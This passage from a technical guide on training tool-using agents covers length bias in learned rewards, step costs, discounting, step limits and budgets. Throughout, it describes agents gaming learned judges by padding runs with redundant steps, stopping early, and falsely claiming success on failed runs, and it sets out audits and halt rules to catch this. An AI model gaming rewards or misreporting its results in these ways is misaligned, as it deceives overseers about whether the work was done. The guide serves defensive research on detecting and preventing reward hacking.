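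A simplified case from their proof shows why the outcome is hard to predict. Suppose a reward adds together length, confidence and true quality. If the developer removes length from the sum, the average quality of the trained policy's outputs changes by

−(covariance of length and quality) / β.

Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the starting policy's longer outputs tend to be better, and raises it if they tend to be worse. The same correction can therefore help one agent and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues prove that when the test data don't come from the starting policy, no score on them can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the test includes the true reward.

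They also retested a published calibration method, which cut the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter answers, and three of them had a stronger length bias than before. Fein and colleagues' method of removing a length direction from a model's activations improved results with four of five reward models. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it removed one bias without strengthening another.

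### What to log during training

To tell whether a change in length is good or bad, a developer should measure true success on an audit set, which contains tasks that the agent never trains on and whose outcomes a program or a person can check. With 200 audited runs at each of two checkpoints and a success rate near 50%, the margin of error on the change in success rate is about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 770 runs at each checkpoint. Using the same tasks at both checkpoints usually makes the comparison more precise.

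The developer should log the following every ten or so training steps at first, because some of the failures above took hold within 30.

- The learned reward and the audited success rate, on the same runs.
- The spread of run lengths, with separate curves for easy and hard tasks and for successes and failures.
- How each run ended. Truncations need their own curve, because a change in the step limit can shift average length without any change in the agent's behaviour.
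- The share of runs that reach a milestone in the hard stage, such as opening the second payment system's records.
- The share of repeated commands and of lookups whose results the agent never uses.
- The correlation between reward and length among runs on the same task, ideally with the same true outcome. GRPO already samples such groups, so this costs little.
- The share of failed runs that claim success, which could rise after a correction for length.
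- The KL difference from the starting policy and, for a discriminator, its AUC on held-out demonstrations.

These measurements are most useful in combination.

| Learned reward | Audited success | Length and behaviour | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | More stop actions before the hard stage | Premature stopping |
| Rises | Flat or falling | More repeated or irrelevant steps | Padding |
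| Rises | Flat or falling | Average length unchanged | Both faults together, or a cue other than length |
| Rises | Rises | Longer runs, more of which complete the hard stage | Real improvement |
| Rises | Rises | Shorter runs that still complete the hard stage | Better efficiency |
| Rises | Rises | More repeated commands | Improvement and padding together |
| Any change | Falls sharply | Runs suddenly become very short or nearly identical | Collapse |

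### When to refit, debias or halt

A reward needs refitting when the agent's runs no longer resemble the data used to fit it. For a discriminator, the clearest sign is an AUC well below 0.5. For a reward model trained on labels, the developer can label recent high-scoring runs, especially the shortest and longest, and add them to the training data. A prompted judge has nothing to refit, so the developer must change its instructions or the evidence it is given, then repeat the cut-and-pad test on the agent's current runs.

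Refitting the reward can change its scale, which makes a curve across versions misleading. To compare versions, the developer can score the same saved runs with each one.

The developer should correct for length, for example with a step cost, if the refitted reward still favours longer or shorter runs among those with the same task and outcome. The effect of a correction depends on the agent, so the developer should first run two short training trials from the same checkpoint, one with the correction and one without. When comparing the two, audited success and the share of false claims matter more than length.

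Training should stop if audited success falls by more than the margin of error while the learned reward rises. Two consecutive audits showing this pattern are a reasonable trigger. Lyu and colleagues used a similar rule, counting a flaw as exploited after a rise of at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row. If runs collapse into near-identical copies, stopping at once is justified.

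After halting training, the developer should return to the last checkpoint with good audited success before training on the repaired reward. In the last row of the refund table, the agent attempts the hard stage in about one run in 3,600. At 256 runs per training step, it would attempt the hard stage about once every 14 steps and complete a refund about once every 35, so even a perfect reward would have very few successes to reinforce.

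## Setting a cost per step or tool call

The simplest correction for a reward that favours long runs is a step cost, a fixed amount that the developer subtracts from the reward for every step or tool call. An extra step then helps the agent only if it raises the learned score by more than that amount. Step costs can also save money. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined 221 runs on GAIA, a set of research questions that require tools, and classed 68% of the calls as removable. But the step cost also applies to steps that a hard task needs, so if it is too high, the agent gets a higher reward by quitting.

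### The highest cost that still rewards an attempt

Suppose an agent has finished the easy part of a task and can either stop or attempt the hard stage. Let

- p be the chance that the hard stage succeeds,
- k be the number of steps it takes,
- q be the learned score for stopping now,
- f be the learned score for trying, failing and admitting it, and
- c be the step cost.

A success scores 1. The agent has already paid for its earlier steps, so they don't affect the choice. Stopping is worth q, and continuing is worth p + (1 − p)f − kc on average. Continuing therefore pays only if

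c < c* = (p + (1 − p)f − q) / k.

In the refund task, p is 0.4 and k is 10. Under the original scores, stopping early scored 0.6 and an attempt averaged 0.48, so the agent does better by quitting even without a step cost, and the developer has to fix the judge before adding one. If a better judge gives 0.3 for stopping early, 0.2 for an honest failure and 1 for a success, then c* = (0.4 + 0.12 − 0.3)/10 = 0.022. If both kinds of failure scored 0, c* would be 0.04, so the undeserved credit nearly halves the highest step cost the developer can set.

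The agent can also quit at the start. If both kinds of failure score 0, a full 22-step attempt is worth 0.4 − 22c, which is positive only when c is below about 0.018. A cost of 0.03 would pass the test at step 12 but would teach the agent never to begin. The developer should therefore calculate the threshold at every point where the agent could plausibly stop, and use the lowest. With the better judge, the lowest threshold is still 0.022.

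### Padding sets a lower limit

Let b be the amount that each redundant step adds to the learned score. Padding raises the net reward whenever b is greater than c, so a uniform cost works only if it lies between b and c*. In the original refund scores, 20 redundant checks raised the reward from 0.6 to 0.7, so b is 0.005. Any cost between 0.005 and 0.022 discourages both padding and quitting.

If each redundant check added 0.03 to the judge's score, no uniform cost would work. At a cost of 0.02, padding would still raise the agent's total reward, and at 0.04, the agent would quit. The developer would have to make the judge score redundant steps lower or set a higher cost for some steps than for others.

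Hard tasks have the lowest c*, because success is less likely and the cost applies to more steps. In the table, q is 0.3 and f is 0.2 throughout.

| Remaining work | Chance of success | Steps | c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 3 | 0.207 |
| Refund | 40% | 10 | 0.022 |
| Very hard | 20% | 20 | 0.003 |

With a uniform cost of 0.01, the agent should attempt the first two tasks and abandon the third. No cost works for the very hard task, even when b is 0.005. When the chance of success is below 12.5%, quitting is the better choice whatever the cost, even if it is zero.

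The chance of success also changes during training. At a cost of 0.01, attempting the refund has a higher expected reward than quitting only if the agent succeeds more than 25% of the time. An agent that starts at 15% would learn to quit before it had enough practice to improve.

These thresholds compare average rewards, but GRPO can favour quitting at any cost above zero. If every attempt at a task fails and scores 0, short and long runs differ only in their step cost. GRPO magnifies even a tiny difference, as it does with a slight preference for length. This is common on hard tasks. If the hard stage succeeds 5% of the time, four attempts will all fail 81% of the time.

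### Discounting also charges for steps

A discount factor γ below 1 has a similar effect, because it reduces a reward's value with each step the agent takes to reach it. With no step cost, continuing with the refund is worthwhile only if γ¹⁰ × 0.52 is greater than 0.3, which requires γ above about 0.947.

An agent gains from adding one redundant step if γ(0.3 + b) is greater than 0.3. When b is 0.005, this happens at any γ above about 0.984, so the workable range for γ is 0.947 to 0.984. The common setting of 0.99 would still reward padding. When b is 0.03, the agent gains from padding at any γ above 0.909, and again no value of γ works.

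Unlike a fixed cost, discounting cannot turn a positive reward negative. If quitting and failing both score 0, attempting the task beats quitting at any γ above zero. But discounting can still favour a short, less reliable method over a longer, more reliable one. A two-step shortcut that succeeds 30% of the time beats a ten-step method that succeeds 40% of the time if γ is below about 0.965.

Discounting has the opposite effect on negative rewards. If a failure scores −1, each further step brings the discounted penalty closer to zero, so a failing agent gains by dragging out the run. A developer can avoid this by discounting only successes, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) did. Kimi-Researcher is a web-research agent that averages 23 steps per task. In a correct run of T steps with reward r, step i receives

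r·γ^(T − i).

Two correct runs of different lengths get the same reward for their last step, but the shorter one gets more for its opening steps. The first step of a 23-step run gets 80% of the final reward with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and only 32% with γ = 0.95. Moonshot AI doesn't report its value of γ or compare its results with training without discounting, so the effect on stopping is unknown. The company found that a model trained to discard unneeded documents from its context took 30% more iterations and performed better, so longer runs can be worthwhile.

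### Ways to charge less for necessary steps

Developers have tried several alternatives to a uniform cost.

| Design | What the agent pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform cost | The same amount for every step | Quitting can pay on hard tasks |
| Cost on successes only | An amount per step if the run succeeds | Failed runs can be padded for free |
| Scaled allowance | Nothing up to a budget for the task, then an amount per extra call | The developer must estimate the budget |
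| Capped multiplier | A growing share of the success reward, up to a limit | Extra steps are free beyond the limit |
| Difficulty scaling | Less on tasks that the agent usually fails | Padding is cheap on hard tasks |
| Late introduction | Nothing until the agent has learned the task | Padding may already be a habit |

Applying the per-step penalty c only to successful runs keeps a low chance of success from making quitting the better choice, provided that a checker identifies real successes. If every failure, including quitting, scores 0 and a 22-step success scores 1 − 22c, attempting the refund has a higher expected score than quitting whenever c is below about 0.045, however rarely the attempt succeeds. Failed runs also all get the same score, so the reward doesn't lead GRPO to favor the shorter ones.

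Ye and colleagues use a related design that multiplies the reward for the result by an efficiency factor. The factor ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 and falls as the agent makes more calls relative to a budget for the task. A success therefore scores at least 0.5. Failures earn partial credit for the evidence they gather, but always less than one third, so even the most efficient failure scores below 0.5. A uniform penalty per step does not guarantee that successes score higher than failures. At c = 0.02, a success that takes 60 steps totals −0.2, while quitting on the first step totals −0.02.

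Before training begins, a language model sets each task's budget by reducing a known successful run to its essential steps. The penalty for an extra call is smaller on tasks with larger budgets. On GAIA, training improved both success and efficiency in five of six combinations of model size and effort setting. In the sixth, the agent matched the original success rate with 58.6% fewer calls. But on four other sets of questions, the 9-billion-parameter model lost accuracy at both effort settings.

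### Experiments with efficiency rewards

*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026), a survey, describes OTC-PO, a 2025 method, as adding a tool-use penalty to training. OTC-PO measures efficiency against the agent's own attempts. According to Ye and colleagues, its target is the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same task. The target can fall as the agent's runs get shorter, which keeps pressure on the agent to make fewer calls.

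Results with this kind of reward are mixed. *ToolSciVer* (2026) tested an OTC-style term in an agent that checks scientific claims. Accuracy rose by 4.24 and 5.14 points on two test sets, while the average number of calls fell from 1.05 to 0.74. *AdaTIR* (2026), which adjusts the cost to task difficulty, reports that OTC lost accuracy, including a 14.2% drop in one comparison. However, that comparison allowed OTC up to three calls and AdaTIR only one, so the methods differed in more than their costs.

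Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, lower the cost on tasks that the agent usually fails. For each question, the agent makes 16 attempts, at least two of them without tools. Let d be the share of attempts that fail, and m the number of calls a run makes beyond the fewest in any correct attempt. The researchers multiply the run's reward by

d + (1 − d)·exp(−βm),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. They never penalise runs without tool calls. At β = 1, two extra calls reduce the reward to 35% of its original value if 12 of the 16 attempts succeed, but only to 89% if two succeed.

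The paper argues that strong penalties early in training stop agents from exploring tools and lead them to avoid tools altogether. Its experiments support this only indirectly, because none of them tested a strong uniform penalty from the start. Moderate values of β improved accuracy and very large ones reduced it. β made little difference in roughly the first 25 training steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the weaker penalty on tasks the agent fails.

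On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, removing the difficulty-scaled penalty raised the average number of calls from 1.99 to 3.49, but exact-match accuracy fell from 42.5% to 39.0%. These agents usually made one to three calls, far fewer than the refund task needs.

The formula also mishandles negative rewards. A badly formatted run scores −1, and extra calls shrink the multiplier, which brings that score closer to zero and softens the penalty for bad formatting. A developer who uses a multiplier should first make sure the reward is never negative.

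### Free allowances and capped multipliers

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) penalize tool calls beyond one and a half times the number the task requires, rounded up. A task that needs four calls therefore has an allowance of six. The penalty is meant to counter padding, which another part of the reward encourages. That part depends on how many of the required calls appear in the run, so extra calls can raise it by chance but never lower it.

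With the published weights, each call beyond the allowance carries a penalty of 0.0125 on a four-call task and 0.005 on a ten-call task. Longer tasks therefore allow more calls without a penalty, and each extra call is penalized less. To test this design, the researchers retrained a 4-billion-parameter model with different rewards and measured its scores on three sets of tool-use tasks.

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
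|---|---|---|---|
| Allowance of 1.5 times the required calls | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| Allowance equal to the required calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |
| No efficiency cost | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |

The strict allowance did worse than having no cost on the first two benchmarks, but the size of the effect is uncertain. When Abdelaziz and colleagues changed only the model that generated the training data, the BFCL score fell by 6.4 points, almost as much as the 6.6 points lost with the strict allowance.

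A generous allowance can also fail to penalize padding. The refund needs 22 steps, so the same rule would allow 33. Run C takes 32 steps and would not be penalized, although it never attempts the hard stage.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, trained customer-service agents to recover when tools fail. A completed task earns the full reward for up to 12 steps, after which they multiply the reward by

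max(0.3, 1 − 0.02 × (steps − 12)).

This gives a multiplier of 0.8 at 22 steps and 0.64 at 30. Training runs stop at 25 steps, so the multiplier never drops below 0.74. The reward for an unfinished task is at most 0.3, in proportion to the required actions that the agent completed, and does not depend on length. An agent can therefore attempt the next stage without losing credit for earlier work. A separate rule removes the whole reward if the agent makes the same call four times, which discourages the crudest padding.

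The trained agent did not become less persistent. When tools failed and the agent had only the standard tools, its runs averaged 13.4 steps, compared with 12.8 for the untrained model given the same recovery advice. The researchers did not train a version without the multiplier, so its effect is unclear. They decided against rewarding agents for giving up on impossible tasks, because this could encourage them to stop too early on possible tasks.

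Adding the cost late can also protect early learning. According to the blogger morluto, the developers of the language model Kimi k1.5 first completed ordinary reinforcement learning, then chose a checkpoint and trained it further with stronger length penalties. That method shortened written answers, not tool-using runs. A reason to wait when training an agent is that c* rises as the agent gets better at the hard stage. Difficulty scaling has a similar effect without a fixed starting point, because the cost grows as the agent succeeds more often.

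### When a judge decides which runs succeeded

Applying the step cost only to successful runs protects less against early stopping when a learned reward decides which runs succeeded. Suppose a judge accepts every real refund, 30% of early stops and 20% of honest failures, and the developer applies the step cost c only to accepted runs. Stopping after 12 steps then has an expected reward of 0.3(1 − 12c), and attempting the refund has an expected reward of 0.52(1 − 22c). Attempting the refund has the higher expected reward only if c is below about 0.028, compared with 0.045 when a checker identifies successes. The limit now also depends on the chance of success, and drops to about 0.014 if that chance falls from 40% to 20%.

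Designs that compare a run with the shortest success can do more damage. If the judge wrongly accepts run A, its 12 steps become the target, and every real refund counts as ten steps too long. With the multiplier from *BENCH2ROBUST*, run A would score 1 and a real refund 0.8, so the efficiency reward would rank the false success above the real one.

A developer can limit this by requiring evidence that the agent did the work. Ye and colleagues prepare a checklist of evidence for each task and raise the cost for any item missing from the run's tool results. For the refund, the checklist could include records from both payment systems, which run A never opens. An agent could still fetch the records without reconciling them, so the developer also needs to check the final state.

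The cost can depend on a judge. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises only the calls that a small language model labels unnecessary, with a penalty weight of 0.5. The model is given the question, the type of tool and the input, but not the result of the call. Such a judge could leave useful steps unpenalised. But if every flagged call incurred the full 0.5 penalty, wrongly flagging more than 4.4% of the calls in the refund's hard stage would push the average cost above c* and make quitting the better choice.

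### Choosing and checking the cost

The developer can estimate most of the quantities in the formula from tests described earlier. In the cut-and-pad test, the padded copies show how much each redundant step adds to the score, and the cut copies show the score for stopping early. Audited attempts by the current agent give the chance of success, the number of steps and the score for an honest failure. The calculation should use the hardest tasks the developer still wants the agent to attempt.

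If 40 of 100 audited refund attempts succeed, the margin of error on the chance of success is about 10 percentage points. That alone puts c* between about 0.014 and 0.030. If b is 0.005, a cost of about 0.01 would be a reasonable starting point. The developer should recalculate the range as the agent's success rate and the judge change.

What the developer counts also matters. A cost per step encourages the agent to pack many operations into one command, which lowers the step count without reducing the work. Counting individual calls removes that incentive when the agent makes several calls in parallel. Abdelaziz and colleagues also count calls, both to set the allowance and to penalize the excess, but for a different reason. If a step requires three parallel calls, an agent that makes all three should not be penalized for two of them.

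### Tool use can collapse without a cost

If an agent stops using tools after the developer adds a step cost, that cost is a likely cause. Ye and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter comparison model with a conventional efficiency reward, and it drifted towards making no tool calls. Their own method avoided this, but it also added a known successful run to each group of attempts and penalized missing evidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the cost.

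Models can also stop using tools when the reward doesn't penalize calls. In *ParaVT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions about long videos. The model first saw an overview of sampled frames and could then call a tool to inspect parts of the video more closely. The reward covered correct answers and correct formatting, with no penalty for tool calls, but the average number of calls still fell from 2.5 to 0 by training step 7.

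The overview often contained enough information to answer the question, so calling the tool gave the model little or no advantage. Many calls were also malformed and could not run. Accuracy on six tests changed by no more than 1.3 points after this training, which suggests that skipping the tool did little harm. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), a visual-reasoning agent's tool use likewise fell towards zero under standard reinforcement learning while its accuracy improved. But removing the tools from the start lowered final accuracy, so they had helped the agent learn even though it later stopped using them.

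Yang and colleagues found two ways to keep the model calling the tool. A penalty for skipping the tool kept the number of calls up, but the formatting remained poor. Varying the overview between 4 and 64 frames made the tool necessary for some questions and raised the average during training to 1.36 calls, compared with 0.02 under standard training. A low call count during training does not always carry over to use, however. Their full method, which also rewarded correct formatting, averaged only 0.21 calls during training, but in tests that always selected the model's most likely output, it used the tool on at least 99.6% of questions in every set.

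The developer can test whether a step cost caused a collapse by training a second copy from the same checkpoint with the cost set to zero and everything else unchanged. If attempts at the hard stage disappear only in the copy with the cost, the cost is probably too high. If they disappear in both copies, lowering the cost will not be enough, and the developer should check whether the tasks require the tools, whether the calls run correctly and whether the judge rewards stopping early.

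## Setting step limits and budgets

A step limit is a cruder way to restrain padding than a per-step penalty. The agent can take steps without penalty until it reaches the limit, and then the run ends. Developers often choose the limit to save memory or computing time, but it also affects what the agent learns about stopping.

A step limit removes long successful runs from the training data. If the support desk's limit is 20 steps, no run can complete the 22-step refund. Every success then comes from an easier task, and the agent learns to stop at the point where an easy task would be finished.

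A run that hits the limit has no stop action and usually no final message, but the learned reward still has to score it. A reward model that treats maximum length as a sign of failure would give a low score to the truncated runs in *SWE-Master* that had already fixed the bug. A judge that takes activity as a sign of progress could treat an unfinished run as complete.

If the agent knows how many steps remain, the limit also changes which action is best. With three steps left, the agent cannot finish a ten-step reconciliation, so it should stop and say so. With 30 steps left, stopping at the same point would be premature.

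### Limits in the task and limits in training

Pardo and colleagues use a two-state task to show why it helps an agent to know how much time remains. The agent can wait in the first state for no reward or jump to the second for a reward of 1. The second state has no exit and gives a reward of -1 per step, so the agent should jump on the last step. An agent that cannot tell how much time remains can do no better than never jumping. Pardo and colleagues therefore include the remaining time in the agent's input when the time limit is part of the task.

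If the limit exists only for training, they add the usual estimate of future reward after a truncation, so the training target for the last step becomes

last reward + γ × estimated value of the cut-off state.

When Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, could see the time remaining in a 300-step task, it learned to leap forward just before the end. The leap gained distance but would have made the robot fall if the run had continued. When training instead used estimated values at the cut-off, the robot learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, even though its training runs lasted only 200.

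For a language-model agent, a limit is part of the task if it also applies when people use the agent, for example because a customer pays for at most 40 tool calls. In that case, the developer should tell the agent after every step how many calls remain. If the limit only saves computing time, it is part of the training setup, and the developer needs to estimate the run's value at the point where it was cut off.

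Some algorithms already produce such estimates. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a second model, the critic, to predict the final reward from any point in a run. GRPO has no critic, so developers who use it must handle cut-off runs differently.

A critic's estimate can still be wrong. A critic trained on a learned reward also learns that reward's errors, such as assigning a high value to states from which the agent can stop with a confident summary. Without discounting, if an agent repeats a harmless action until every cut-off, the critic may keep the value it first assigned, because no run ends on its own to correct it. Letting a small share of runs continue to a much higher limit would provide that correction.

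### Agents that can see their budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a simple budget tracker. Before each step, it adds a note showing the agent how many calls it has used and has left for each tool. This requires no training, but small models may not use the information well.

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) showed agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters their total and remaining budget at every turn. The untrained models struggled to succeed within budget. Training on task success alone, with the budget still visible, worked less well than also penalising overspending. With the penalties, agents learned to adjust their spending to the stated budget and task difficulty, including at budgets they had not seen in training.

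The study compared eleven training objectives, all using a real success signal. One ends the run when it reaches the budget, while most of the others let the agent exceed the budget and then reduce its reward. Letting the agent continue keeps long successful runs as examples, which matters most when few runs succeed within the budget.

No objective was best on every measure. A penalty that grows gradually once the agent exceeds the budget most often gave the highest success rate within a given budget. A flat score of −1 for any overspend was generally best at keeping agents within budget.

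A flat −1 for running over budget can make stopping early the better choice when a learned reward gives credit for it. Under the better judge from the discussion of step costs, stopping before the hard stage of the refund scores 0.3 and attempting it averages 0.52. Suppose a share x of attempts run over budget, regardless of whether they would have succeeded. If those runs score 0, an attempt is worth 0.52(1 − x), which beats stopping as long as x is below about 42%. If they score −1, an attempt is worth 0.52(1 − x) − x, which beats stopping only if x is below about 14%.

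Knowing the budget also doesn't ensure that an agent stops for a good reason. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested search agents, mainly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, whose tools kept returning useless results. Giving the agents more information changed when they stopped but not what evidence they stopped on. Disabling the failing tool after an agent had judged five results useless did make the agent's decision to give up depend on the evidence.

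### How a short limit taught an agent to quit

Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed account of how a step limit affects stopping in *Thinking vs. Doing*. They trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model, to operate websites. Their algorithm keeps only the runs labelled as successes and trains the agent to repeat the actions in them. A run that hits the limit gets a reward of 0, so the agent never learns from it.

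They first compared training limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. The agent trained with a limit of 5 improved quickly, then got worse with more training. In tests it often stopped prematurely, even though every agent could take up to 30 steps. Most WebArena tasks take around six steps, so a limit of 5 excluded many ordinary successful runs from training. The agent trained with a limit of 20 learned slowly. At first it treated going back and clicking random links as useful, because those actions appeared in successful runs.

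Shen and colleagues then tried raising the limit during training, in a method called Test-Time Interaction (TTI). They compared two schedules that both started at 10 steps. The additive schedule raised the limit by one step per round, and the multiplicative schedule raised it by ten steps per round up to 30. After ten rounds, the additive schedule reached 29.50% success and the multiplicative one 32.25%, a gap of less than two tasks on a test of only 62. The additive limit had also risen to only about 20 by then, so the schedules differed in their final limits as well as in how fast they raised them.

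The main experiments were much larger. A prompted judge, Gemma 3 27B, used each run's actions and screenshots to label which runs succeeded. The second set of tasks, WebVoyager, uses live websites.

| Training limit | WebVoyager success | WebArena success |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| Growing from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

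On a held-out set of WebVoyager tasks, the agent with a 10-step limit took fewer steps as training went on. With a limit of 30, runs quickly grew longer as the agent explored aimlessly. With the growing limit, runs first became shorter, then longer once the limit reached 30, and the agent began to backtrack and start new searches more often. The extra exploration did not help on Amazon tasks, where the growing limit scored 48.3%, against 74.1% for the fixed limit of 10.

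These experiments cannot separate the effect of the limit from those of the judge and the training method. The judge's verdicts matched those of WebArena's evaluator 88.9% of the time. If its error rate was the same for successes and failures, and 18.3% of runs actually succeeded, about 36% of the runs it accepted would be failures. Some of those could be confident early stops, which the agent would then copy.

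The first WebArena experiment has a similar gap, because the paper doesn't specify how its successful runs were labelled. The training method may also favour short runs by itself, since it trains only on successes and gives an early, lucky one as much weight as a careful one. Short limits also produced fewer successes and shorter runs, which left less training data. To isolate the limit's effect, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with verified successes and equal amounts of data.

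The runs with a fixed limit of 30 and those with a limit that grows to 30 use the same judge and algorithm, so the difference between them is good evidence that the early limit matters. Two other projects give similar reasons for raising the limit during training. In preliminary experiments for *AgentGym-RL* (2025), starting with a large limit led to redundant reasoning, unproductive actions and eventually a collapse in training. *Long-MDR* (2026) starts its research agents with a low limit because, early in training, extra tool calls mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong.

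### Asking the agent to check again

Shen and colleagues also tested a remedy that needs no training. When the untrained agent declared a task finished, they prompted it to pause, look at the page again and either confirm its answer or continue. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time. In one case, it had found the right address and then noticed that the task was to change it.

One check raised success on the 62 WebArena tasks from 23.81% to 26.14%, and several checks raised it to at least 28%. Using a similar amount of computation to think longer before each action, or to vote among candidate actions, raised success by less than three percentage points. But repeated checks sometimes led the agent to replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and success on map tasks fell.

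The prompt also helped agents trained with the growing limit, especially early in training, when they were more likely to stop too soon. A developer can use the prompt as a quick test for premature stopping. If an agent often declares a task finished but succeeds only after one more prompt, it has been stopping while it could still make progress.

### What to do with runs that hit the limit

A developer without a reliable critic has three main ways to treat a cut-off run.

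| Treatment | Effect on stopping | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Score it as a failure | Encourages the agent to finish sooner, with or without success | Limits that users will also face |
| Exclude it from the update | Removes a noisy penalty but can make running on free | Tight limits used only in training |
| Score the unfinished part | Rewards progress but gives little practice at stopping | Long tasks with verified runs to learn from |

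Scoring every cut-off run as a failure has the effect calculated above for overspending. Once the limit cuts off more than about 42% of refund attempts, the agent does better by stopping early.

An alternative is to run the usual tests on whatever work exists at the cut-off, but Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) explains why this can backfire for coding agents. An agent might fix a bug within ten steps without realising it, then edit random files until the limit. If its code still passes the tests, rewarding the run also reinforces the pointless edits.

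Together AI instead excludes runs that reach the step limit, the maximum text length or a time limit, so only a deliberate submission can earn a reward. In a comparison using a 14-billion-parameter model, this filter prevented or delayed a collapse in training. The agent also wrote less per step but took more steps, which the developers interpret as a shift from long thinking to more interaction.

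More steps could also mean that the agent kept going because it was not penalized for being cut off. The main agent's success rate on real software bugs rose from 23% to 42%, so the extra steps were probably not all wasted. But DeepSWE's reward came from real tests, and with a learned reward, a rise in steps could just as easily be padding.

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang et al., 2026) shows how excluding cut-off runs from training can make them more common. If neither the agent nor the critic learns from cut-off runs, training maximises the average reward among completed runs instead of all runs. Suppose one policy completes 90% of its runs with an average reward of 0.5, and another completes 10% with an average of 0.8. If cut-off runs are worth nothing, the first averages 0.45 across all runs and the second 0.08, but training with this filter favours the second.

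Zhou and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 9-billion-parameter model to write long answers to coding problems. Reward among completed answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100%. When they excluded no cut-off answers, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Training was most stable when they excluded cut-off answers from the agent's update but kept them in the critic's training data, though cut-offs still spiked around step 160.

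A developer using GRPO can give cut-off runs a score of 0 when calculating the group's mean, then leave them out of the update. The zeros lower the mean, so completed runs get more credit. This encourages the agent to finish, but it also encourages confident early stops if the learned reward overrates them.

Exclusion matters less when the limit is high. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), which trained models on single answers, found that exclusion helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. In the final stage of training, the model trained without exclusion did better.

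*CUA-Gym* (2026) warns that dropping runs that outgrow the model's memory removes the late turns that decide success and biases the agent towards early-turn behaviour. It instead splits long runs into slices and replaces old screenshots with short text, so fewer than 1% of slices are too long to fit.

### Scoring the unfinished part

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Contextual Early Reward, a way to score runs before they finish. The method relies on the observation that coding agents often recover from small mistakes but rarely abandon a wrong theory of what caused a bug. The first part of a run can therefore reveal a good deal about whether it will succeed.

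Before training, a strong language model compares earlier runs on each task with their test results and writes a list of criteria, such as whether the agent reproduced the bug. A criterion stays on the list only if it helps rank pairs of runs in the same order as the tests. The researchers then adjust the criteria's weights to improve this agreement.

During training, each attempt lasts at most 40 turns. A cheaper model scores the visible part of the attempt on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of those scores. The agent learns from comparisons within a group of attempts, as in GRPO, and each group has eight. If the scores don't distinguish the attempts, the system discards the group and samples another.

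The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter model on three different splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 training tasks and 200 test tasks.

| Training | Bugs fixed in tests |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| Full runs, real tests | 49.7% |
| Full runs, real tests, updating only the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Runs stopped at 40 turns, Contextual Early Reward | 51.6% |

Contextual Early Reward also used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, including the judge's. The third row shows that updating only the early turns does not explain the gain. Part of the advantage may come from having more groups to learn from. With full runs, all eight attempts received the same test reward in 34.3% of groups, so the agent learned nothing from them, while the judge rejected only 9.9% of groups. However, the gain over full runs is small, and the reported margins of error don't account for chance differences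 between training runs.

The judge ranked pairs of runs in the same order as the tests only 60.9% of the time. Some disagreements may be reasonable, since a run that starts well can still end badly, but others are probably errors that an agent could exploit over longer training.

The method also needs test results to build its criteria, and a developer without a checker won't have them. In preliminary experiments, criteria that a weaker model wrote without those results worked less well as a reward than real tests. Training runs averaged 37.3 turns, so many probably reached the cut-off and gave the agent little practice at deciding when to stop. A developer could add a smaller number of full runs with verified outcomes to teach that decision.

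### Rewards that rise towards a budget

A length reward that peaks at a target is a softer alternative to a limit. In *Train Long, Think Short*, Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of this reward for a model that solves mathematics problems. For an answer of ℓ tokens and a budget of L tokens, the rising version gives a reward of ℓ/L up to the budget, while the flat version gives the full reward. Above the budget, both rewards fall steadily and reach zero at 2L.

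Across five test sets, the rising reward averaged 57.9% accuracy with 135 tokens, and the flat reward averaged 55.0% with 94 tokens. The accuracy gap was widest on competition problems, where the rising reward reached 37.4% and the flat reward 30.8%. The flat reward gives the model no incentive to use the available budget, so the model may produce answers that are too short for hard problems.

This experiment concerns the length of written reasoning rather than the number of agent steps, and a program checked the answers. For an agent with a learned reward, a rising bonus would directly reward padding. With a budget of 33 steps, run A would receive 36% of the bonus, a real 22-step refund 67%, and the padded run C 97%. A flat bonus would give all three the same amount. An agent developer who wants to encourage longer attempts should therefore give a rising bonus only for verified successes.

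Hammoud and colleagues also shrank the budget during training, from 256 tokens to 87. On school arithmetic, their model reached 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for a fixed budget of 87, with answers of about the same length. The model could already solve most of these problems within 256 tokens, just as most WebArena tasks fit within TTI's first limit of 10 steps. Both agents therefore started with enough room to succeed on most tasks, so this result may not contradict the case for growing limits.

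### Choosing a limit from successful runs

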